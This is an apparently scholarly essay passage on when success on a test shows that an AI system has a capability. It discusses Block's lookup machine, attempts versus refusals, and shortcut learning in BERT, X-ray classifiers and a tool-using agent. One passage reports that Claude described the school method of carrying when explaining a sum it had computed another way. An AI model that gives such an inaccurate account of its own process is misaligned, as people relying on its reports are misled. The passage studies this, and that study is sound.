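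The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each answer is a single token, its chance of getting one sum right is 1 in 100,000, and its chance of getting ten right in a row is 1 in 10⁵⁰. UNIFORM could still get all ten right by luck, but that would not mean it can add.

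People mostly judge one another's abilities by results too. A firm evaluates a bookkeeper by checking her accounts, without examining how her brain produced them. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Dummett applied this standard to Martians and robots. If one behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a human language, he wrote, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

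Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), quotes this passage and accepts part of it. He imagines that we trade with Martians, write for their journals and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Block says that concluding they were not intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". But he rejects Dummett's broader claim that internal processes matter only through their effects on behaviour.

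### A machine that looks up every reply

Block criticizes a definition of intelligence based on the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell them apart. If intelligence means passing this test, the test can never give a wrong result. Bridgman's definition of length had the same problem.

Judges are also easy to fool. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published a program that imitated a psychiatrist by searching each remark for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

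Block therefore gives his opponents a better definition of intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition does not depend on a judge, and it covers intelligent people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, since they have the capacity without using it.

He then describes a machine that meets the definition. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since even its clever puns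 are ones the programmers thought of.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one kind of process cannot produce intelligent behaviour. He does not require all intelligent beings to share a process, so the Martians still count as intelligent.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. He accepts that his machine has the capacity to reply sensibly, and his argument depends on this. He contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which lacks that capacity because it emits sensible replies only when somebody at the other end hears the questions. Block's example therefore supports the view that results are enough for having a capability. His machine can hold an hour's sensible conversation, and how it produces its replies matters only to whether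 it thinks.

Block supports his verdict with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. He seems brilliant, and because the two games are identical, he is certain either to win one and lose the other or to draw both. But Jones could not use this method against a single opponent. His success therefore resembles the incomplete table's, and it only weakly supports a claim about a machine that never fails within the hour.

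Block argues in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it echoes other people's intelligence, as the chess story might suggest. A machine with the same list would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He admits that he cannot say exactly what richer processing a machine would need to be intelligent.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine is not intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone with poetry that another person whispers to him. Perhaps reciting prepared lines is a different kind of behaviour from speaking for oneself, even when the words are the same. But this distinction depends on where the words come from, so accepting it means accepting much of what Block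 wanted to show.

### Whether the machine could exist

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe.

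Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are proposing a definition of intelligence, and a definition must hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. They could instead present their claim as a principle for psychology, but Block says they have given no reason to expect it to be useful there.

Block also suggests smaller versions. Programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. They could store a branching tree with one reply to each of the judge's possible remarks, so that only the judge's 50 sentences add branches. Block estimates that this would reduce the total from 10¹⁵⁰⁰ to about 10⁷⁵⁰. They could also combine a smaller tree with tricks like Weizenbaum's and aim only to match an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. Block admits that these changes only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

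The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore defended an amended definition, which requires sensible replies from a process that avoids the explosion. Block answers that this amendment concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also finds it unclear whether a system must avoid the explosion altogether, which might exclude people, or only postpone it for long enough, which might let some version of his machine qualify.

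Block also describes a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could continue for a year by solving the same equations repeatedly, so the amendment might not exclude it. Block thinks the computer would not be doing philosophy when you were, but he acknowledges that his argument for this is incomplete. The example is less persuasive than the list, because a calculation that tracks every particle also tracks every step your brain takes.

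Block's reply protects his claim about the concept of intelligence, but the size of the list still matters to anyone who tests real systems. A table of all two-digit sums would fit in a thin booklet, so a perfect record on those sums does not rule out lookup. But no physical list could cover every possible hour-long conversation, so a system that replies sensibly to whatever the judge types must construct some of its answers, though its methods could be as crude as Weizenbaum's.

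### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin also think that reliable success is not enough, but for a different reason. They imagine a man, Kevin, who has to distinguish Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A dim room may lower his performance without changing his competence, so an account of capabilities has to separate performance from competence. It also has to explain why success is sometimes weak evidence of competence.

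Suppose Kevin correctly sorts every vase in a test as genuine or forged. He may have seen them all before and remembered their labels, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which in this collection happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he is using a method that happens to give the right answers without being able to tell a forgery from a genuine vase. Harding and Sharadin require an account of capabilities to explain why such coincidental successes are not evidence of the ability, a requirement they call non-coincidence.

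Harding and Sharadin say in a footnote that the two activities must give different answers in some possible case. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, or had a heuristic that was right about all vases, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the complete table can add two-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin therefore depart from the view that results are enough, but only when the results would differ somewhere.

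Their definition adapts the old view that people can do something if they would do it if they tried. A model has a capability, on this definition, if under some set of background conditions it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at the task. They call such outputs attempts, without claiming that models have intentions.

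An explanation is better if it predicts more accurately what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user then changes 23 to 24, the model should answer 58 if it was adding, but still 57 if it was repeating the number it was told to output. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for attempts involves changing the input in this way.

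Outputs that are not attempts don't count for or against the capability. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 38 of the other 40 right, it scores 38 per cent under ordinary marking but 95 per cent on its attempts. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 666 refusals on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark were not evidence of ignorance. Harding and Sharadin explain much safety training in the same way, saying that it makes a model less likely to attempt hate speech, for instance, but doesn't make its attempts less successful.

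Discarding outputs also creates problems. A model that attempts only three questions could get all three right, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when the attempts cover a narrow range. A harder case is a model trained so well that it never attempts hate speech under any prompt. We would probably say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment requiring that the model be able to take some action that would typically lead to success.

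They also concede that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Genuine understanding of language and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together might be such a pair. To distinguish them, researchers may need to study the model's internal computation.

This is in some tension with what they say about Kevin. When he has memorised only the vases in a test, they say he is recognising vases rather than detecting forgeries. When he has memorised every Ming vase, they say he detects forgeries by using his memory. His mental process is the same in both cases, and only the range of vases he has memorised differs. So on their view, what Kevin is doing depends partly on how well his method would work on vases outside the test.

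### Mimics and competence

Physical objects can also produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. The simple conditional analysis says that a cup is fragile if it would break when struck. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* lists counterexamples by four philosophers, including Mark Johnston. One of Johnston's examples is a gold chalice that an angel dislikes and will shatter if anyone drops it. The chalice would break when dropped, but it only mimics fragility.

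An object can also have a disposition without displaying it. A glass stuffed with packing material is still fragile, even if it would survive a fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says that nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

Block's two-way radio mimics the capacity to converse, and Hans mimicked arithmetic. In each case someone outside supplied the answers, and the performance would fail without that person. A language model that passes every sum to a calculator also mimics addition if we treat the calculator as separate, but if we count the calculator as part of the system, the whole system can add.

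These examples show that the cause of the success has to be inside the system, but not what kind of cause it has to be. The complete table and Block's list are inside their machines, and nobody supplies answers while the machines run, so someone who thinks the table cannot add needs a further argument.

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the philosopher Ernest Sosa imposes a related requirement on individual successes. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. It is apt only if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back on target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa similarly treats knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

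This requirement explains what is wrong when Kevin sorts vases by their condition. He gets the right answers because of how the collection happens to be arranged, not because of any competence at detecting forgeries. How the requirement applies to the complete table is less clear. Sosa regards a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, in suitable conditions. The table doesn't try in any ordinary sense, but it does in Harding and Sharadin's thin sense, and its stored sums dispose it to succeed every time. On that reading, its answers are correct because of its competence. A philosopher who disagrees has to explain why stored answers cannot amount to a competence, and the idea of aptness doesn't supply a reason.

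### Whether the process has to be human

Millière and Rathkopf think that people often wrongly reject a model's competence because of mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any substantive difference from human strategy as evidence that a model's solution lacks generality. Suppose a model learns a general algorithm for addition that differs from the one people use. A mechanistic chauvinist would deny that the model was competent, even if it added better than any person. Millière and Rathkopf think competence depends on how general and flexible the system's computations are.

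They say that a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it couldn't handle new cases. This is true of the table of 6,000 sums. But if the task is two-digit addition, the complete table leaves no new cases, so their reason doesn't apply. They could answer that generality means reaching beyond the stated domain, to sums such as 100 + 100. But the adder has limits too, and if it can handle only numbers below a million, someone has to decide whether that is general enough.

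A more serious objection is that some capability terms name a process. A text in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines* points out that the same movements could be throwing if one mental state caused them and a dance to get ants off if another did. Similarly, a pianist who plays a memorised sonata with the score open isn't sight-reading, even if every note is the same as if she were. A child who recites a picture book from memory while turning the pages isn't reading it either.

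These examples show that process can be part of what a capability is. But none of the terms requires a *human* process, so the examples don't justify denying a capability to a machine just because it works differently from a person. Sight-reading, for instance, requires that the printed notes guide the playing. A machine with a camera could meet that condition, and we could check by changing a note in the score and seeing whether the playing changes to match.

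Words such as "reasoning" are harder, because people disagree about which steps they imply. If reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises by steps that preserve truth, a machine could do it in many ways. If it means following the steps that people follow, a model that follows different steps does not reason. Critics who use the word this way should say so. Millière and Rathkopf warn against including physical implementation in the definition of a competence. If a competence requires neurons, a silicon computer lacks it by definition, and no experiment is relevant.

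They accept that human abilities are a sensible starting point. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions other systems must satisfy. Researchers may then revise their list of capabilities as they learn how models work. Block's point about the Martians was similar, though he also argued that a particular kind of process is never enough for intelligence.

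### Many mechanisms behind one answer

So far each system has had a single process, but Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models usually have several. They compare a model to a jury in which a new panel each day reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. Some jurors have relevant expertise, while others judge the witnesses by their manner. On the last day the jury has to deliver one verdict. Similarly, each layer of a model reads from a shared internal state and adds to it, and mechanisms of varying quality contribute to the output. They call this polyphony.

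One of their examples comes from research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92. Another uses the final digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Neither pathway could do the sum alone, but together they give 95. The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because the correct sum is then the closest number with the right final digit. An estimate of 89 would be off by 6 and lead to 85.

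When Claude adds, one pathway produces a rough estimate and another corrects it. The estimate would be a poor method by itself, but the two pathways work together. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the estimate alone that Claude cannot really add. An argument that a model succeeds by coincidence should therefore address the whole combination of mechanisms.

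They also warn against assuming that a model understands a task only when it uses one particular good mechanism. In a study of GPT-2, an older language model, researchers searched twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a task on its own, and found several that overlapped little. A model that isn't using one of these parts may therefore be doing the task equally well with another.

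Abilities that usually go together in people can be separate in a language model. When asked how it had added two numbers to get 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. A pupil who can explain carrying can usually do it, so teachers reasonably treat the explanation as evidence that the pupil can add this way. In a language model, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the sum.

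Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" that controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states reflect the structure of the subject, and not by accident, and it uses those states in a way that would reliably produce correct answers. Understanding has *depth*, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and *hold*, which depends on how reliably the circuitry controls what the model does. If cruder mechanisms often override a model's excellent method, that model could score the same as one that always follows a mediocre method.

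Queloz and Beckmann argue against "indifferentists", who say that we needn't worry about how a model reaches its outputs as long as we like them. In their example, a doctor consults a model about an unusual patient. The model has scored 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark, but she can't tell from that score whether to trust its answer about this patient. She could look at its record on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. She therefore needs to know about something in the model that carries over from old cases to new ones.

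The argument is convincing for unusual patients but weaker for routine ones. If a clinic has tested the model on a random sample of patients, and its future patients come from the same population, it can estimate the error rate well without knowing how the model produces its outputs.

The definition also leaves the complete table's status unclear. The table records the correct sum for every pair of two-digit numbers because somebody copied the sums from correct arithmetic. It could count as sound circuitry for that narrow task, though with little depth. If it does, even an account centred on process does not exclude lookup from a complete table.

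### What the claim is for

People usually make capability claims to inform a decision, and how much the process matters depends on the decision. When the aim is to judge potential harm, it may be enough to know that the model can produce the output. Working malware does the same damage whether the model designed it or reproduced it from its training data.

The amount of success required also varies. Harding and Sharadin point out that a harmful capability, such as writing hate speech, can be worrying even if the model shows it in only one kind of situation. A success rate of one in 1,000 would be too low for Kevin to be hired to spot forgeries. But if a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 independent attempts, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

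Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. Kevin has no general ability to spot forgeries, but an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can rely on him to spot them. Conversely, if a perfect filter blocks every harmful output from a dangerous model, the model and filter together cannot cause that harm, but the model keeps the ability to cause it. Anyone who obtained the model without the filter would have a dangerous system.

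Kevin's method matters if the auctioneer buys a new collection. His memory will not help with vases he has never seen, and judging by condition will fail if the new forgeries are well preserved. Method also matters to a psychologist who wants to explain how people add. The complete table gives perfect answers but would be useless for this, because the explanation needs strong equivalence, or at least a similar algorithm.

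This purpose-relative answer explains much of the disagreement, but the purposes are hard to keep separate. Assessing harm often involves extrapolation. One model may recite a known method for making a toxin, while another can also work out new methods. Both would get the same score on a test of known methods, so a regulator who looked only at present success would miss that the second could be much more dangerous later. Developers often cannot list in advance what users will ask, so they may not know whether a model's memorised answers cover the questions it will get in deployment.

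It is also unclear whether the purpose changes which capabilities a system has or only which ones we ask about. Suppose the auctioneer says Kevin can detect forgeries and a museum curator says he can't. Both can be right under Harding and Sharadin's distinction, since the auctioneer is talking about the auction house and the curator about Ming vases in general. Kevin's abilities are then the same for both, and their purposes only determine which ability they care about.

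Distinguishing general from local success solves the problem only if there is some vase on which Kevin would fail. Block's machine has no such failures within its hour-long conversation, so the distinction does not settle whether it thinks. A judge who enjoyed the conversation might still want to know whether anything had been thinking about her remarks, and deciding what to use the machine for would not answer that question.

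## When does reliance on a cue undermine a capability claim?

A system that relies on a cue fails where the cue stops matching the right answer. But people rely on cues too. A radiologist infers pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs, and we don't conclude that she can't diagnose it. We therefore need a way to tell when reliance on a cue undermines a capability claim.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend testing systems on examples that differ systematically from their training data, because shortcuts tend to fail there. Harding and Sharadin add that only inputs a model could meet in deployment should count when we judge what it can do there. The following four conditions are a synthesis of these ideas with the distinction between competence and performance, and no single source supplies them. Reliance on a cue undermines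 a capability claim when:

1. the system's output depends on the cue;
2. the cue and the property under test come apart somewhere in the target domain;
3. the system performs worse there;
4. no auxiliary factor explains the drop.

Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss a cow on a beach, where cows do sometimes stand. If changing only the background changes the answer, the output depends on the grass. Beach photographs may instead be harder for another reason, such as being taken from further away. A tester can check this with photographs of cows on grass taken from the same distance.

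A cue in the data undermines the claim that a classifier can recognize cows only if the classifier uses the cue and fails without it. Photographs of cows may often include grass, but a particular classifier may ignore it. Another may use the grass when it is present and the animal's shape when it isn't, so it still recognizes a cow on a beach.

Whether a cue reliably indicates a property depends on the domain. Many classifiers label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they rely more on texture than on shape. This undermines the claim that they recognize objects the way people do, but not the claim that they can sort ordinary photographs, since no real cat has an elephant's skin.

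### What a cue is worth

A system that only follows a cue is right exactly as often as the cue indicates the right answer. If the cue does so in 90 per cent of test items but only half of the cases in the target domain, the system will score 90 per cent on the test and 50 per cent in the domain, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

Most systems are probably mixtures. Imagine one that follows the cue on 60 per cent of items and works out the rest with 95 per cent accuracy. Its scores are

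test: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 95 = 92

target domain: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 95 = 68

The score drops by 24 points when the cue's reliability drops by 40. Dividing 24 by 40 gives 0.6, the share of items on which the system follows the cue. This estimate is right only if accuracy on the other items stays the same. If blurred pictures lower that accuracy to 85 per cent, the total score falls to 64, a drop of 28 points, and the estimate rises to 0.7. The tester would then blame the cue for errors that the blur caused.

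A tester can sometimes detect reliance on a cue using only the original test. Suppose the cue points to the right answer in 90 of 100 items and to a wrong one in the other 10. A system that only follows the cue will get the 90 right and miss the other 10. A system that ignores the cue but also scores 90 should get about 81 of the 90 and 9 of the 10.

When performance drops in only part of the domain, we can narrow the claim instead of withdrawing it. A classifier that fails on beaches may still recognise cows in a field, which could be all a farmer needs. But the narrower claim holds only if the cue tracks the property within that domain. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that label a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep. A classifier that responds to grass alone would report cows in an empty field, so even the narrower claim would be false.

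### How shortcuts arise in training

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart equally well by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned to go by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

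Nothing in the training pictures favoured the rule the researchers wanted. The usual test for networks would not have revealed the problem, because developers normally split one collection of examples at random into training and test sets, so a cue in the first is also in the second. A larger collection doesn't help much, because if most cows stand on grass, most cows in a larger collection will too.

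Several aspects of training then favour the easy rule. Networks learn to classify by reducing a measure of error that does not depend on which feature produced a right answer. The most common measure provides little pressure for further learning once a network has found a simple predictor, and the usual procedure for adjusting the network's parameters also favours simple functions. The network's design also affects which rules it can learn. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns at every position, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons.

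### BERT and shared words

In natural language inference, a system has to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made from its words, but it would then wrongly accept that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same hypothesis.

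In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models for this rule, including Google's BERT, after training them on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The rule applied to 2,419 of these pairs, in which the hypothesis repeated words from the premise, and it gave the right answer for 2,158 of them (89 per cent). The 261 exceptions made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training set. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the rule about shared words.

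McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. The rule that such overlap means entailment is right for half of them. BERT had scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test.

| What the hypothesis repeats from the premise | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words that are not a continuous run | 95% | 16% |
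| A continuous run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase | 98% | 16% |

BERT almost always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. The six figures average 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but a guesser would have scored about 50 per cent in both columns.

The difficulty of the sentences doesn't alone explain BERT's pattern of results. McCoy and colleagues gave some of the sentences to 95 online participants, who did about equally well where the rule was right (75 per cent) and where it was wrong (77 per cent). They averaged 76 per cent overall, while other researchers had reported 92 per cent for similar participants on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97 per cent.

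HANS gives weaker evidence that BERT's answers depended on the shared words, because all of its hypotheses share their words with the premise. Naik and colleagues had earlier varied this cue by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which reduced the overlap without changing the right answer. They found signs that inference models used the cue. BERT also did not always answer that the premise implied the hypothesis when the words were shared. It scored 39 per cent on items such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not imply "The presidents saw the tourists", although it scored zero when the hypothesis only swapped subject and object.

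The failure seems to have come more from BERT's training examples than from its design. McCoy and colleagues retrained it with 30,000 extra pairs built on the same templates as HANS, and it then got almost everything right. It could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some kinds of sentence left out. In one case the extra pairs included passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then scored zero on the missing kind, probably because it had learned a new shortcut, that passive premises never imply the hypothesis. The retraining did help on a separate test of comparative sentences, where accuracy on pairs that break the rule rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short pairs, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

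Harding and Sharadin compare BERT's success on MNLI to Kevin's sorting of vases by their condition. The comparison is fair if the claim is that BERT can tell what English sentences imply. A narrower claim about sentence pairs like those in MNLI still holds, because BERT classified about 84 per cent of them correctly.

### BERT and "not"

In another test, BERT received a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, which are assumptions that link a reason to a claim. It had to pick the warrant that supported the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. One warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the other is that they all do. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on this task twenty times. The best run scored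 77 per cent, three points below the average for untrained people.

Some words helped predict which warrant was correct. In 64 per cent of all items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct 61 per cent of the time. In the test items, that warrant was correct only 52 per cent of the time, so "not" alone cannot account for BERT's score. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not".

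Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to judge, but the best run still scored 71 per cent. The best score was 75 per cent with warrants and reasons, and 73 per cent with warrants and claims. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71 and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's 77 per cent score.

Adding these gains together is not convincing, because each figure comes from the best of many runs and gains from different sources need not add up. The median run scored 67.5 per cent on warrants alone, 57.4 on warrants with reasons and 50.3 on warrants with claims, so the extra text lowered the score in a typical run.

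Their other experiment is much stronger. For each item they added a copy with the opposite claim, which made the other warrant correct. A system that looks only at the warrants picks the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of each pair right. BERT averaged 50 per cent on the enlarged test, and its best run scored 53. If the opposite claims had merely confused BERT, it could have guessed on the copies and still scored up to 77 per cent on the originals, or about 64 per cent overall.

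Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is reasonable for a model trained on their 1,210 examples, but BERT might have learned more from better ones. Neither study's results carry over to current language models, which are much larger and have had different training. A high HANS score from a current model would also need careful interpretation, because HANS has been public since 2019 and the model could have scored higher by seeing its examples in training.

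### Removing part of the input

Niven and Kao's experiment with warrants alone is a partial-input test, in which the tester removes something that the intended method needs and sees how well the system still does. Other researchers have given inference models only the hypothesis and found that the models scored far above chance. Geirhos and colleagues mention models that answered questions about a film without seeing it, and others that wrote plausible captions for images without seeing them.

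Imagine a model that gets 80 per cent on image questions with four options each, and 50 per cent when the tester removes the images. Pure guessing would give 25 per cent. If the model can answer a share *s* of the questions from the text and guesses the rest, then

s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.5

so *s* is one third. The model could get a third of the questions right without seeing anything, and its success on those questions is no evidence that it can interpret images.

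A model that can answer without the images might still use them when it has them. Someone with her eyes shut would probably answer "yellow" if asked the colour of a banana in a picture, but with her eyes open she would look. A better test of whether the model uses the image is to show it a green banana. If it still outputs "yellow", its answer depends on the text.

A low score without the images doesn't prove that the model sees well. The model may rely on a cue in the image, such as the grass behind a cow, or on a combination of image and text that disappears when the tester removes either one. Some models may also refuse to answer a question about a missing image. This refusal is an auxiliary factor that would make the text seem less useful to the model than it is.

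Whether the tester removes the input before training or only at test time also matters. Niven and Kao trained a separate version of BERT on warrants alone, so its 71 per cent shows that the warrants contain cues a model can learn, but not that the version trained on complete items used those cues. Removing the images only at test time examines the model people actually use, but also gives it an unfamiliar kind of question.

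Adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan gave for animals, Geirhos and colleagues propose never crediting a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain its results. This rule is useful for choosing what to test next, but it is too strong for deciding whether a system has the ability. In the image example, text alone could explain 50 of the model's 80 points but not the other 30, and the model may have used the image for some of the 50 as well.

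### Chest X-rays

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 images of COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images without it came from a single American institution. Any feature that differed consistently between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

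The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images likewise did worse on images from the original sources.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. One was that complex networks are more prone to learning cues, but simpler networks did no better. Another was that the labels meant different things. Images in publications probably show signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

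The researchers also tested particular cues, including the small marker on an X-ray that shows which side of the patient is which. The marker's style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the networks' predictions moved towards the disease status that usually went with each marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. The networks' output therefore depended on the markers, which have no reliable connection with COVID-19 elsewhere.

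If a network relied on the markers alone, the capability claim would fail even if it were narrowed to one hospital. A hospital that uses one style of marker puts it on images of both sick and healthy patients, so the marker doesn't show who is ill.

Testing a network at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the cue may still work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex in images from the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that uses sex as a cue keeps part of its score. To find the shortcut, testers need cases where the cue predicts the wrong answer, such as women with COVID-19 and men without it.

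Researchers can also look for possible shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one feature, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate a collection's COVID-19 images from its other images, a diagnostic model trained on that collection could use the feature as a shortcut, though it may not. These single-feature models could separate the images in COVIDx, an open collection from computer scientists, but not those in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A collection without sharpness or contrast cues may still contain others.

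### Agents that search when they see a tag

A cue can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spurious Tool Use* with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, on 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. In one version of the training set, every factual question began with an irrelevant tag that looked like an entry in a web index.

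The researchers then added the tag to problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The model's rate of searching rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, while its accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4 per cent without the tag and 83.0 with it. This result hardly weakens the claim that the model can solve school mathematics problems, but anyone who claims that it can judge when a search is necessary has to withdraw or narrow that claim. A benchmark that checks only final answers would not detect the increase in searching.

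Another cue was an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. With this instruction, accuracy on a harder set of problems fell from 57.4 to 48.8 per cent. But a model that had never seen the instruction in training also lost 5.2 points, so the instruction itself seems to account for part of the drop, and the learned shortcut may explain only the remaining 3.4 points. On GSM8K, where the instruction did not affect the other model, the drop was 11.8 points.

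The shortcut depended on how often the cue and the search tool went together in training. When they did so in at least 80 per cent of examples, the instruction raised the search rate on the harder problems by 12 to 22 points. At 70 per cent or less, the increase was at most about two points.

When the researchers instead put tags that suggested programming on the mathematics problems, the tags had little effect on the use of Python for factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model got much better at the factual questions during training but hardly improved at mathematics. They conclude that a model forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. The evidence for this is thin, because the model learned only one of the two tools well and the researchers ran each condition once. The extra searches almost disappeared when another language model judged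 each tool call and the training penalised unnecessary ones.

### Diagnostic signs

The cloudy patches that a radiologist looks for are also just correlates of pneumonia. Other conditions can cause them, and some patients with pneumonia have clear X-rays. One difference from the hospital's marker is that pneumonia causes the patches, so that correlation should hold for patients anywhere, while the correlation between pneumonia and a style of marker holds only in a particular collection of images.

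A cue can be useful for diagnosis without being an effect of the disease. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that a system might infer COVID-19 from a patient's age because the disease is more common in older people. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se" but said that doctors would not expect it and could not see the system using it.

A doctor who doesn't know that a system relies on age could make a wrong diagnosis even if the link between age and the disease is real. Suppose she knows that 20 per cent of the elderly patients at her clinic have the disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. She believes that a positive result is six times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. After a positive result for an elderly patient, she multiplies the odds by six to get 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. But if the system gives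 a positive result for every elderly patient, the result reflects only the patient's age, which her starting odds already include, so the probability is still 20 per cent.

Age can be a legitimate sign for one claim and a shortcut for another. A system meant to estimate who is likely to have COVID-19 can use age, as long as age is still linked to the disease among the patients it will be used on. But relying on age undermines a claim that the system finds evidence of the disease in the lungs, because it would give the same answer for two patients of the same age whose lungs looked quite different.

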